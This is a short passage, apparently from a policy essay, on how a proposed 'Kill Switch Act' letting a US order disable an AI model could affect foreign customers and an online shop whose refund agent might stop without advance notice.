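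Customers abroad would have the opposite problem, because an American order could take away a model they depend on without their own government having any say. The Kill Switch Act would entitle the online shop to notice only "to the extent practicable", so the shop might first learn of the order when its refund agent stopped replying.
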